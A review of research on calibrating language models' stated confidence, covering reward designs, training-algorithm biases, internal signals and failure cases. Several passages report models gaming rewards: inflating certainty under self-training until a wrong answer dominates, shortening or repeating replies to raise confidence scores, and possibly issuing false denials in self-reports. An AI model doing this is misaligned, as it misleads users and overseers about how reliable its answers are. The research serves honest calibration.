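Suppose a forecaster knew only the RLCR model's accuracy on each test and gave that percentage as the confidence for every answer. Averaged over the six tests, the forecaster's Brier score would be 0.17, better than the model's 0.21 (lower is better). On HotpotQA, the model does better, scoring 0.21 against the forecaster's 0.24. So RLCR's confidence contains information about individual answers, but on unfamiliar tests the error in its overall confidence level outweighs that information. A user who could check a sample of answers could correct the level, as with any signal that discriminates well but is poorly calibrated.

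*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) repeated RLCR on three models, training them on mathematics and testing them on six sets of other questions. ECE on those sets was 0.20 to 0.28, compared with 0.48 to 0.53 after correctness-only training, so both the improvement and the remaining error seem general.

The paper's own method reduced the ECE further, to between 0.16 and 0.19. The model also states its confidence during its reasoning, and it loses points for that confidence if the answer is wrong. If the answer is right, it loses points for any gap between its two confidence statements. These penalties reward the model for understating its confidence. If both have a weight of 1, a model with a 60% chance of being right scores best by claiming only about 48% for its answer. That could reduce the ECE just by offsetting overconfidence. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC on unfamiliar questions was 0.54 with either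 method, which fits this explanation. For Qwen3-8B it rose from 0.66 to 0.69, so the extra confidence statement may also have carried some information.

### Training the confidence separately from the answer

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used log loss as the reward, with limits that keep it finite at 0% and 100% confidence. The model answered first, then rated its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. Training treated the answer as fixed and affected only the rating. This prevented deliberately wrong answers, but it also means the method can't improve the answers.

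After training on TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B was reportedly substantially better calibrated, and the improvement carried over to medical and common-sense questions without further training. Before training, the model's stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.35. Leng and colleagues' two methods left it at 0.33 and 0.36 in the same comparison. These methods rely on a reward model instead of an answer key, so they had little factual information to calibrate against.

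Damani and colleagues tested a similar separation by starting from the correctness-only model and using the Brier reward to train only the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy held up and the ECE on HotpotQA fell to 0.08, but the AUROC was 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. They suggest that correctness-only training may make it harder for a model to learn confidence afterward, or that learning to answer and learning to judge answers may help each other.

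#### Averaging over risk thresholds

Wu and colleagues derived their reward by averaging over risk thresholds, and it is the same as RLCR's. Their experiments therefore test that reward a second time, on a four-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, the AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.79 after correctness-only training. A smoothed version of the ECE fell from 0.56 to 0.18, and accuracy rose slightly, from 36.1% to 39.5%.

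Wu and colleagues then tested the model on SimpleQA, where it got only 6% of the questions right. Training on mathematics had raised its AUROC there from 0.56 to 0.70 and reduced its calibration error from 0.82 to 0.46. They call calibration a transferable "meta-skill". The rise in AUROC supports this to some extent, but a model with a calibration error of 0.46 and an accuracy of 6% is still badly overconfident.

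The training algorithm also trains a second network, the critic, to predict each reply's reward. As a confidence score, this prediction had the lowest calibration error of all on BeyondAIME, 0.06, but an error of 0.67 on SimpleQA. Good calibration on familiar questions is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on other questions.

#### Separate rewards for separate words

In Ma and colleagues' method, decoupled calibration policy optimisation (DCPO), the model learns to answer and to state its confidence together, but from different rewards. The words of the reasoning and answer get the usual reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The words that state the confidence get a reward of −|c − target|, where c is the stated confidence and the target is a weighted average of this answer's correctness (1 or 0) and the share of all eight answers to the question that were right.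 That share varies less by chance than a single outcome does.

Tan and colleagues point out that a reward based on the absolute difference is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose 60% of the answers to a question are right, the two parts of the target have equal weight, and the model can't tell which answers are right. The target is then 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones. Because right answers are more common, the model does best by always claiming 80%. If the target were only the share of right answers, the best report would be 60%.

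In practice, the mixture worked better than either part alone. The table gives averages over five sets of competition problems for Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, asked for its confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO, target is this answer only | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| DCPO, target is the group's share only | 60.5% | 0.209 |
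| DCPO without separate rewards | 57.3% | 0.258 |

DCPO's calibration was only slightly better than RLCR's, so its main advantage was in accuracy. RLCR's loss of accuracy is 0.9 or 3.9 points, depending on whether the correctness-only model it is compared with had to state its confidence. That model got 60.4% when it didn't have to. About half of DCPO's lead over RLCR disappeared when DCPO stopped using the group's share, so separating the rewards can't explain the whole lead.

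### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma and colleagues argue that combined rewards like RLCR's reduce accuracy because the goals of accuracy and calibration pull an overconfident model in opposite directions. Damani and colleagues prove that giving the answer most likely to be right, with an honest confidence, is best for both goals. Both claims can be true, because the goals can conflict over the next training step even when the same reply is best for both.

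Ma and colleagues' argument compares two gradients, the directions of change that would most quickly improve accuracy and calibration. Let R be 1 for a right reply and 0 for a wrong one, φ the confidence of a reply, and ℓ the loss for a gap between average confidence C and accuracy. In their analysis, the inner product of the two gradients is

−(∂ℓ/∂C) · Cov(R, φ)

The inner product is negative when the directions conflict. If the model is overconfident, raising C increases the loss, so the first factor is negative. Under the paper's assumption that right replies tend to be more confident than wrong ones, the covariance is positive, so the product is negative.

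For example, suppose half of a model's replies are careful and half are hasty. Careful replies are right 70% of the time, with 95% stated confidence, and hasty ones are right 30% of the time, with 85% stated confidence. Overall accuracy is 50% and average confidence is 90%. Training for accuracy favours careful replies, but writing more of them also raises average confidence. If a training step could change only the mix of replies, the quickest way to lower average confidence towards 50% would be to write more hasty ones.

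But the model can also change the confidence it states. If it writes only careful replies and claims 70% confidence, it has the highest accuracy available and perfect calibration. This is the shared optimum in Damani and colleagues' proof. A conflict during training doesn't remove that optimum, but it could slow training or leave the model short of the optimum when training stops.

The conflict also depends on treating accuracy as a fixed target. In the example, writing only careful replies would raise accuracy to 70% and confidence to 95%, so the gap would shrink from 40 points to 25. This holds generally for a squared gap. If A is the accuracy and it can change along with the confidence, the inner product becomes

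2(C − A) · [Var(R) − Cov(R, φ)]

This can't be negative for an overconfident model. Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so its covariance with R can't exceed the variance of R.

RLCR scores each reply against its own outcome instead of comparing averages. In the example, the average Brier penalty is 0.27 for a careful reply and 0.51 for a hasty one, so the calibration term favours careful replies too. Ma and colleagues' proof therefore doesn't directly explain why RLCR loses accuracy.

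The loss in accuracy varies widely. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics, RLCR reached 72.7% accuracy, compared with 72.9% for rewarding correctness alone. Lee and Lee found losses of 2.0, 0.6 and 7.4 points in their three models. In Ma and colleagues' tests, RLCR lost almost no accuracy on MATH-500, but on the much harder AIME 2024, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 32.8%.

Weak incentives on hard problems may be one reason. When a model has a 10% chance of being right, a small improvement in that chance adds only a fifth as much reward under RLCR as under a reward for correctness alone. At 90%, it adds 1.8 times as much. Rewarding the answer and the confidence separately avoids this, because the answer's reward then depends only on correctness.

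### How the learning algorithm can spoil a sound reward

Under a proper scoring rule, a model does best by reporting its true confidence, but only if the training algorithm does not distort the reward. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) showed that a standard algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), does distort it. GRPO compares each reply's reward with the group's average, as in the RLCR example, then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation to keep updates similar in size across questions.

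Models predicted the probability of events that could turn out either way, with log loss as the reward. The first experiment used a minimal model and made-up questions in 20 categories, and each category had its own true probability. In the second, Qwen3-4B predicted whether suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a certain pattern of gene activity in human cells, and laboratory results supplied the outcomes.

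| Algorithm | Invented data, ECE | Invented data, AUROC | Gene experiments, ECE | Gene experiments, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |

With the division, the minimal model's predictions moved to 99% for every category with a true probability above 50% and to 1% for every category below it. Accuracy depends only on which side of 50% a prediction falls, so it was almost the same with or without the division, and a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

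A group of two predictions, the smallest possible, shows how the bias arises. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one prediction is 70% and the other is 99%. The table gives the adjusted reward for the 99% prediction.

| | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average subtracted, no division | +0.17 | −1.70 | −0.39 |
| Average subtracted, then divided | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

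Log loss discourages the 99% prediction because the penalty when it is wrong far exceeds the gain when it is right, even though it is right more often. Those large penalties also make the rewards in the group vary more, so the algorithm divides the rewards by a larger number. In a group of two, this division completely removes the difference in size between penalties and gains, so the result depends only on which prediction was closer to the outcome. The 99% prediction is closer 70% of the time.

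Larger groups keep some information about size, but the bias compounds. Let σ₁ be the typical standard deviation of rewards when the event happens, and σ₀ when it doesn't. The division multiplies the odds of the best report by about σ₀/σ₁. When predictions cluster closely around a value c, that ratio is roughly c/(1 − c). If the model starts out honest at 70%, its best report becomes 84%. Once its predictions cluster there, the best report rises to 93%, and then to 97%. If predictions start below 50%, the same process drives them towards zero.

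The calculation gives the same result for the Brier score. Bereket and Leskovec found the same pattern in estimates of the adjusted rewards, although they didn't train a model with a Brier reward. Damani and colleagues left the division out of RLCR.

The bias should be weaker when a model answers questions instead of predicting events, because a group of replies then often contains both right and wrong answers, and the algorithm divides all of their rewards by the same number. The bias returns when every reply in the group gives the same answer, since they are then all right or all wrong. This might explain why Damani and colleagues found that RLCR models used the whole range of confidence, while Ma and colleagues found that RLCR pushed confidence to the extremes. Ma and colleagues use the standard form of GRPO, and if they also used it for their version of RLCR, the division could have caused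 the difference.

### What the training questions must provide

These methods need a reliable answer key, because a model learns to predict the grader's verdict. Damani and colleagues found that errors by the program that graded math answers could make training unstable, so they kept only problems with numerical answers. Bani-Harouni and colleagues counted a TriviaQA answer as right if its words overlapped enough with the reference answer. A stated confidence of 80% from their model therefore estimates the chance of enough overlap, which is usually, but not always, the same as the chance of being right.

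The questions must also vary in difficulty in ways the model can detect. Otherwise the model would do best by always stating the same confidence. HotpotQA-Modified varies the difficulty by withholding key passages from two thirds of its questions.

Training on too narrow a range of problem difficulty may lead to poor calibration on unfamiliar tests. For their mathematics training, Damani and colleagues removed problems that an older model solved more than 70% of the time. The resulting model answered 90% of CommonsenseQA questions correctly but had an expected calibration error of 0.34, so it was underconfident on these easy questions. They suggest training on more diverse data, which seems the most obvious remedy, but they haven't yet shown how much it would help.

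All of these experiments used models with eight billion parameters or fewer. Larger models might have more accurate information about their own errors, in which case the same reward could improve their calibration more.

### Longer answers and tasks without an answer key

A single confidence score is of little use for a long reply that mixes true and false statements. Tan and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Zhang and others in which the model gives a confidence score for every sentence and earns a log-loss reward for each score. The method requires a judge that can check every sentence.

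Wu and colleagues tried to do without such a judge. Their model stated a confidence for each step of a mathematical solution, but they checked only the final answer. To compute the reward, they combined the confidences by either multiplying them or taking the lowest. Multiplying allows each step to be overconfident. For example, ten steps at 80% give a product of only 11%, which is reasonable for a solution that is probably wrong, even though 80% may be far too high for the faulty step. With the lowest confidence, the model can reach 11% overall only by giving at least one step 11%, and it has a reason to choose the weakest step.

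GPT-5 then judged the individual steps. Taking the lowest number gave an AUROC of 0.79 for steps and multiplying the numbers gave 0.74, compared with 0.62 before training. The better method still had a calibration error of 0.26 for steps, and that figure depends on GPT-5's judgement.

Agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, present a similar difficulty if the grader checks only whether the task succeeded. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the critic's estimate dropped when the model noticed a contradiction, but not at the earlier mistake that caused it. A reward based only on the final result would presumably teach an agent to estimate its overall chance of success, but not to identify which step the user should check.

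Some questions have several reasonable answers. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) extended RLCR by having a model list three answers, each with its own confidence and Brier penalty. Given a patient's symptoms, it might list tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%. On a set of medical cases, the lists contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 in three separate replies from a model trained with ordinary RLCR. But the first diagnosis on the list was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the ordinary model's single diagnosis. The paper reports better calibration for the lists as a whole.

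The gene experiments suggest a way to train on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. A model can predict the result of an experiment or a future event, and the actual outcome can then serve as the correct answer. This doesn't help with essays, advice or summaries, because no later event shows whether their statements were right.

#### Separate rewards for self-reports

OpenAI has used separate rewards to train what it calls "confessions". After its main answer, the model writes a second report on whether that answer had faults, such as a guess or an instruction it didn't follow. A grader rewards the report only for honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. A model that guessed can therefore keep whatever the guess earned and gain more by admitting it. Under a single combined reward, the admission might lower its score.

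This removes a reason to hide faults, but the grader still has to detect them. If it can't detect that an answer was a guess, a false denial in the report may score as well as an admission. The main answer can also still sound certain, because its reward hasn't changed, so a user benefits only if someone reads the report.

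## Are there confidence signals that a model cannot easily fake?

Developers can measure how a model produced an answer instead of training it to state its confidence accurately. Such measurements would be hard to fake if they worked like index signals in biology, such as the pitch of a frog's croak. The closest equivalents in a language model are the probability it gives to the words in its answer, the agreement among its answers when a question is repeated, the length of its reasoning, and the internal activity that produces its words.

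All of these measurements can carry information about p, the chance that the answer is right. But none is a true index, because training changes the weights that each one depends on, whereas a frog can't rebuild its vocal apparatus.

### Answer probability

Software can record the probability that a model gave to each token of its answer. Damani and colleagues averaged these probabilities over the answer. The average should be lower when the model spreads probability across several answers. Pretraining favours probabilities that match actual frequencies.

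After correctness-only training, the average probability that the model gave the words of its answer had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, while the model's stated confidence was no better than chance. But the ECE of this average was 0.36, and since the model got 63% of the questions right, its mean across questions must have been about 99%. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually commits to an answer while reasoning, so it is nearly certain of the words when it writes them. On the six unfamiliar tests, the AUROC was 0.60 and the ECE was 0.42.

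Ranking can survive such a change because it depends only on order. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on three equally large groups of questions, and training then multiplies the odds it assigns to every answer by 100 without changing which answers are right.

| Answers that are right | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 99.3% |
| 75% | 75% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.9% |

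The AUROC is 0.68 before and after training, while the ECE rises from 0 to 0.25. But training may not affect all questions equally. If it multiplied the odds by only 10 in the last group, the probability for that group would be 98.9%, and the most reliable answers would rank last in confidence.

Reasoning may change how a model's answer probability relates to correctness. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, using the same model weights. A formula combined six signals to predict whether an answer was right. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the coefficient on answer probability was positive with reasoning off and negative with it on. With reasoning on, a more probable answer was therefore more likely to be wrong than a less probable one with similar values on the other five signals.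 Probability alone might still rank right answers above wrong ones, and the sign did not change in the 32-billion-parameter model.

### Agreement among repeated answers

When a model answers the same question repeatedly, its answers tend to stay the same if it has learned the fact and vary if it is guessing, as DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays did. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) compared this agreement with answer probability and stated confidence in three models. Agreement among 20 answers had the highest average AUROC on familiar types of question. However, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, agreement had an AUROC of 0.90 on TriviaQA but only 0.55 on a set of questions that require combining several facts.

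On multiple-choice questions, luck limits every measure of this kind. Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% of four-option science questions right, where random guessing would get 25%. Althoubi calculates that if the model either knew the answer or guessed at random, 53% of its right answers were lucky. Nothing in its output could separate those from unlucky guesses, so the highest possible AUROC would be about 0.74. Agreement reached 0.61, which is less poor compared with that maximum than with a perfect score of 1.

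Reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more likely to match. On a set of competition mathematics problems, two wrong answers to the same problem from Qwen3-8B matched 38% of the time with reasoning off and 51% with it on. The rate rose in all ten of Althoubi's comparisons, across two model sizes and five benchmarks. It also rose in all nine comparisons limited to problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. Agreement between answers was still a good signal on the mathematics problems, but its AUROC fell from 0.95 with reasoning off to 0.92 with it on.

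### Length of reasoning

Models often write more before a wrong answer than before a right one. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) therefore treated a longer reasoning trace as a sign of lower confidence. They tested four 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on ten datasets, and length had an average AUROC within 0.03 of stated confidence's. For OpenThinker2-32B, length's AUROC ranged from 0.62 on a difficult set of graduate-level questions to 0.81 on TriviaQA. Putting the two signals on the same scale and adding them gave the best result in 110 of 120 tests.

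Long traces contain more points where the model could have continued in very different ways, often marked by words such as "maybe" and "wait". Devic and colleagues found that counting occurrences of the 50 words with the most uncertain continuations predicted correctness about as well as length did. Length still predicted correctness among questions of similar difficulty, so hard problems taking more steps can't be the whole explanation.

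The training algorithm could also have created the pattern. Standard GRPO divides the penalty for a wrong answer by its length, so long wrong answers are penalised less. Devic and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics with and without this division. The AUROC of length rose slightly either way, from 0.56 to 0.58 with the division and to 0.59 without it. Stated confidence became less informative over the same training, with its AUROC falling from 0.62 to 0.56 and 0.57 respectively.

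Devic and colleagues conclude that length becomes a useful signal only after reasoning training. But on the competition mathematics problems, Althoubi found that the AUROC of length was 0.84 to 0.93 in all eight models tested and was highest in Gemma-3-27B, which had no reasoning training. The kind of question probably explains the difference. Most of Devic and colleagues' datasets consist of multiple-choice or factual questions, whose answers vary less in length. Althoubi's results on multiple-choice questions were similar to theirs.

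A single long trace is weak evidence that an answer is wrong. In *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong trace was 1.3 to 4.8 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark, but the two distributions overlapped substantially. Length also weakened more than the other signals when Althoubi moved to other benchmarks. It would be easy to change, too, because developers might reward brevity to save money, and that could shorten right and wrong traces alike.

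### Classifiers that read activations

A model computes a long list of numbers, its activations, at every token it processes. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of these numbers to predict whether the model's answer will be right. Researchers fit the weights using examples of right and wrong answers. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne et al., 2025) applied probes after the model had read a question but before it wrote anything. Probes trained on trivia also predicted correctness on other sets of factual questions, and did so better than the models' stated confidence. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted whether a program would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.66 for prompt length alone.

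Such a probe may mostly recognise hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that, early in the reasoning, activations added little to a measure of question difficulty when comparing answers to different questions. They did help to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty can't explain. Recognising hard questions is useful to a user, but a probe that learns to do so on one dataset may fail on another. In the RLCR study, a linear probe on the correctness-only model had an AUROC of just 0.55 on HotpotQA and 0.53 on unfamiliar tests.

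Activations may contain information that the model doesn't express in words. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that the direction in activation space that predicts accuracy is nearly at right angles to the one behind stated confidence. If so, a model's activations could shift far towards "likely wrong" with almost no effect on the percentage it states.

If a developer rewarded a model for its score on a probe, training could change the activations without making the answers any more accurate.

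### What happens when training rewards certainty

Because these measures need no answer key, several research groups have used them as rewards. They hope that a model will improve by becoming more certain, since its more certain answers tend to be right. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) compared five such rewards by training a small base model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. One reward gave a point to each answer that matched the majority of the model's own answers. The other four rewarded various forms of high probability or low entropy, where entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability.

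At first, the majority reward worked as well as or better than a reward based on the correct answers. Later, agreement kept rising while accuracy fell. Changing the training settings delayed the decline but almost never prevented it, and even with the most stable settings the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports the same sequence and suggests stopping training early.

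The majority reward gives no advantage to being right. A wrong answer that the model gives every time earns as much as a right one, so there is no extra cost for bluffing. Let P be the probability of the majority answer and β the weight of the penalty for changing the model. In He and colleagues' analysis, the best response to one round of rewards is

P_new = P e^(1/β) / (P e^(1/β) + 1 − P)

Suppose a model gives a wrong date 40% of the time, the right date 35% of the time and other dates 25% of the time. With β = 1, three full rounds would raise the wrong date to 93% and reduce the right one to 4%. Actual training moves only part of the way in each round, but He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability still approaches 100%, as long as the same answer stays in the majority.

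This also explains the early gains, because giving the leading answer more often raises accuracy when that answer is right. When He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, its top answer changed from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one. In the other 22, the top answer stayed the same and the model became more confident in it.

The models also raised their confidence scores in ways that had nothing to do with choosing an answer. A reward that multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens favours short replies. Ten tokens at 95% each have a joint probability of 60%, while a hundred have 0.6%. The model trained on this reward began to give overly brief answers. Rewards that average entropy over the reply favour predictable text and led to repetition.

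According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), rewarding low entropy helps only if the model already gives good solutions a useful share of its probability and its confidence correlates with correctness on the questions at hand. *No Free Lunch* (2025) reports that internal rewards improve base models early in training but do little for models already tuned to follow instructions. He et al. found that training on small datasets avoided collapse because it changed the model's behaviour less broadly.

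How the reward enters training also matters. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) describes a model that collapsed when the researchers maximised its certainty directly, but trained stably when they used certainty only to weight its replies relative to one another. In tests by He and colleagues, this reward was among the slowest to degrade. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reduced collapse by taking the reward from something other than the current model's answers to the same question. Such changes make certainty harder to inflate, but they don't show whether a widely shared answer is true.

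### Using internal measures as a teacher

It is safer to use these measures to teach a model what confidence to report. If a model gives the same answer in 12 of 20 attempts, the target is 60%, and reporting 90% scores worse, so the model can't gain by claiming more certainty than the measurement shows. Models need this training to use hedging words accurately, since Liu and Cohan found that these words only loosely reflect how often a model's answers agree.

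Elicitation-then-calibration (EliCal), the method in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, trains an added component to output a confidence score before the model answers. It freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of new ones along with the component. The first stage trains these additions to predict agreement on more than 560,000 questions, which requires no answer key. The second stage trains them on about 1,000 questions with correctness labels. Both stages minimize the squared difference between the score and its target. The table shows AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

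| Confidence measure | Familiar datasets | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Answer probability, adjusted for length | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Agreement among 20 answers | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Trained to predict agreement only | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Trained on 1,000 labels only | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| EliCal, agreement then 1,000 labels | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Trained on all 560,000 labels | 0.86 | 0.86 |

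Predicting agreement worked almost as well as measuring it, without having to sample 20 answers. The 1,000 labels then taught the system where agreement is misleading. On questions that require combining facts, the AUROC was 0.55 for agreement and 0.82 for EliCal, a gain that can't come from just adjusting the overall level of confidence. The first stage didn't need precise measurements of agreement, since sampling two answers per question gave nearly the same final result as sampling 20.

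Most questions in both columns are short factual ones based on Wikipedia, so the second column isn't a demanding test. EliCal also produces a number from an added component without changing the model's wording. A user would benefit only if the developer displayed the number or used it to decide when the model should abstain or search for information.

*From Sampling to Cognition* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a model's stated confidence directly. The training target starts from the share of ten sampled answers that are right and is adjusted for how the wrong ones are distributed. If all ten are wrong and different, the target is zero, but if all ten give the same wrong answer, it is 25%. The 25% target matches the model's apparent belief more closely, but zero would serve the user better in both cases. The method still reduced the average ECE from 0.25 to 0.06 and raised the AUROC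 from 0.57 to 0.67. It needs an answer key for every training question.

#### Marking doubt during the reasoning

A confidence score at the end of a reply comes too late to change the answer. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) compares such a score with a marker that the model writes during its reasoning when it is unsure of a fact. When the score was trained with the same reward as RLCR, the ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.05 and accuracy rose slightly. The share of errors that came with more than 70% confidence fell from 89% to 4%.

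Guo and colleagues also examined the model's activations. Training changed them little overall, mainly in the late layers, where wrong answers now led to low confidence numbers instead of high ones. They infer that the original model already had a weak signal of its own reliability and that training connected that signal to the model's words. The evidence fits this account but doesn't rule out that training created part of the signal.

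A right answer scored 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and scored 0 with it. Under these rewards, using the marker gives a higher expected score when the chance of being right is below 57%. Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that contained the marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy rose from 18% to 29%, but some of that gain may come from formatting, because the model also learned to finish with a clearly labelled answer, which it had previously done only 59% of the time.

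The marker lets a system look up a doubtful fact before the model settles on an answer. Guo and colleagues added a probe that read the activations around the marker, and used it to decide whether to search. On their development set, the marker and probe together triggered a search for 88% of the questions that the model would have got wrong.

### Errors that look like knowledge

A model that has learned something false can be as consistent about it as about a fact. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a model's wrong default answer a self-consistent error if 15 sampled answers all mean the same thing as it does. They tested how well several measures separate right answers from self-consistent errors and from other errors. The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on a set of science questions.

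| Measure | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Model's own true-or-false judgement | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Agreement (semantic entropy) | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on other questions | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on similar questions | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Same probe plus a second model's activations | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Agreement fails almost by definition, since all the answers agree on these errors. But the other measures, including the probes, also did much worse, so the activations behind these errors look more like those behind right answers.

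Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so self-consistent errors make up a growing share of the total. Training could produce more self-consistent errors, because rewarding only correctness tends to concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers, and rewarding agreement does so directly.

The second model helped because different models tend to be wrong about different things. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. A second model would help less with a misconception that is common in the text both models learned from.
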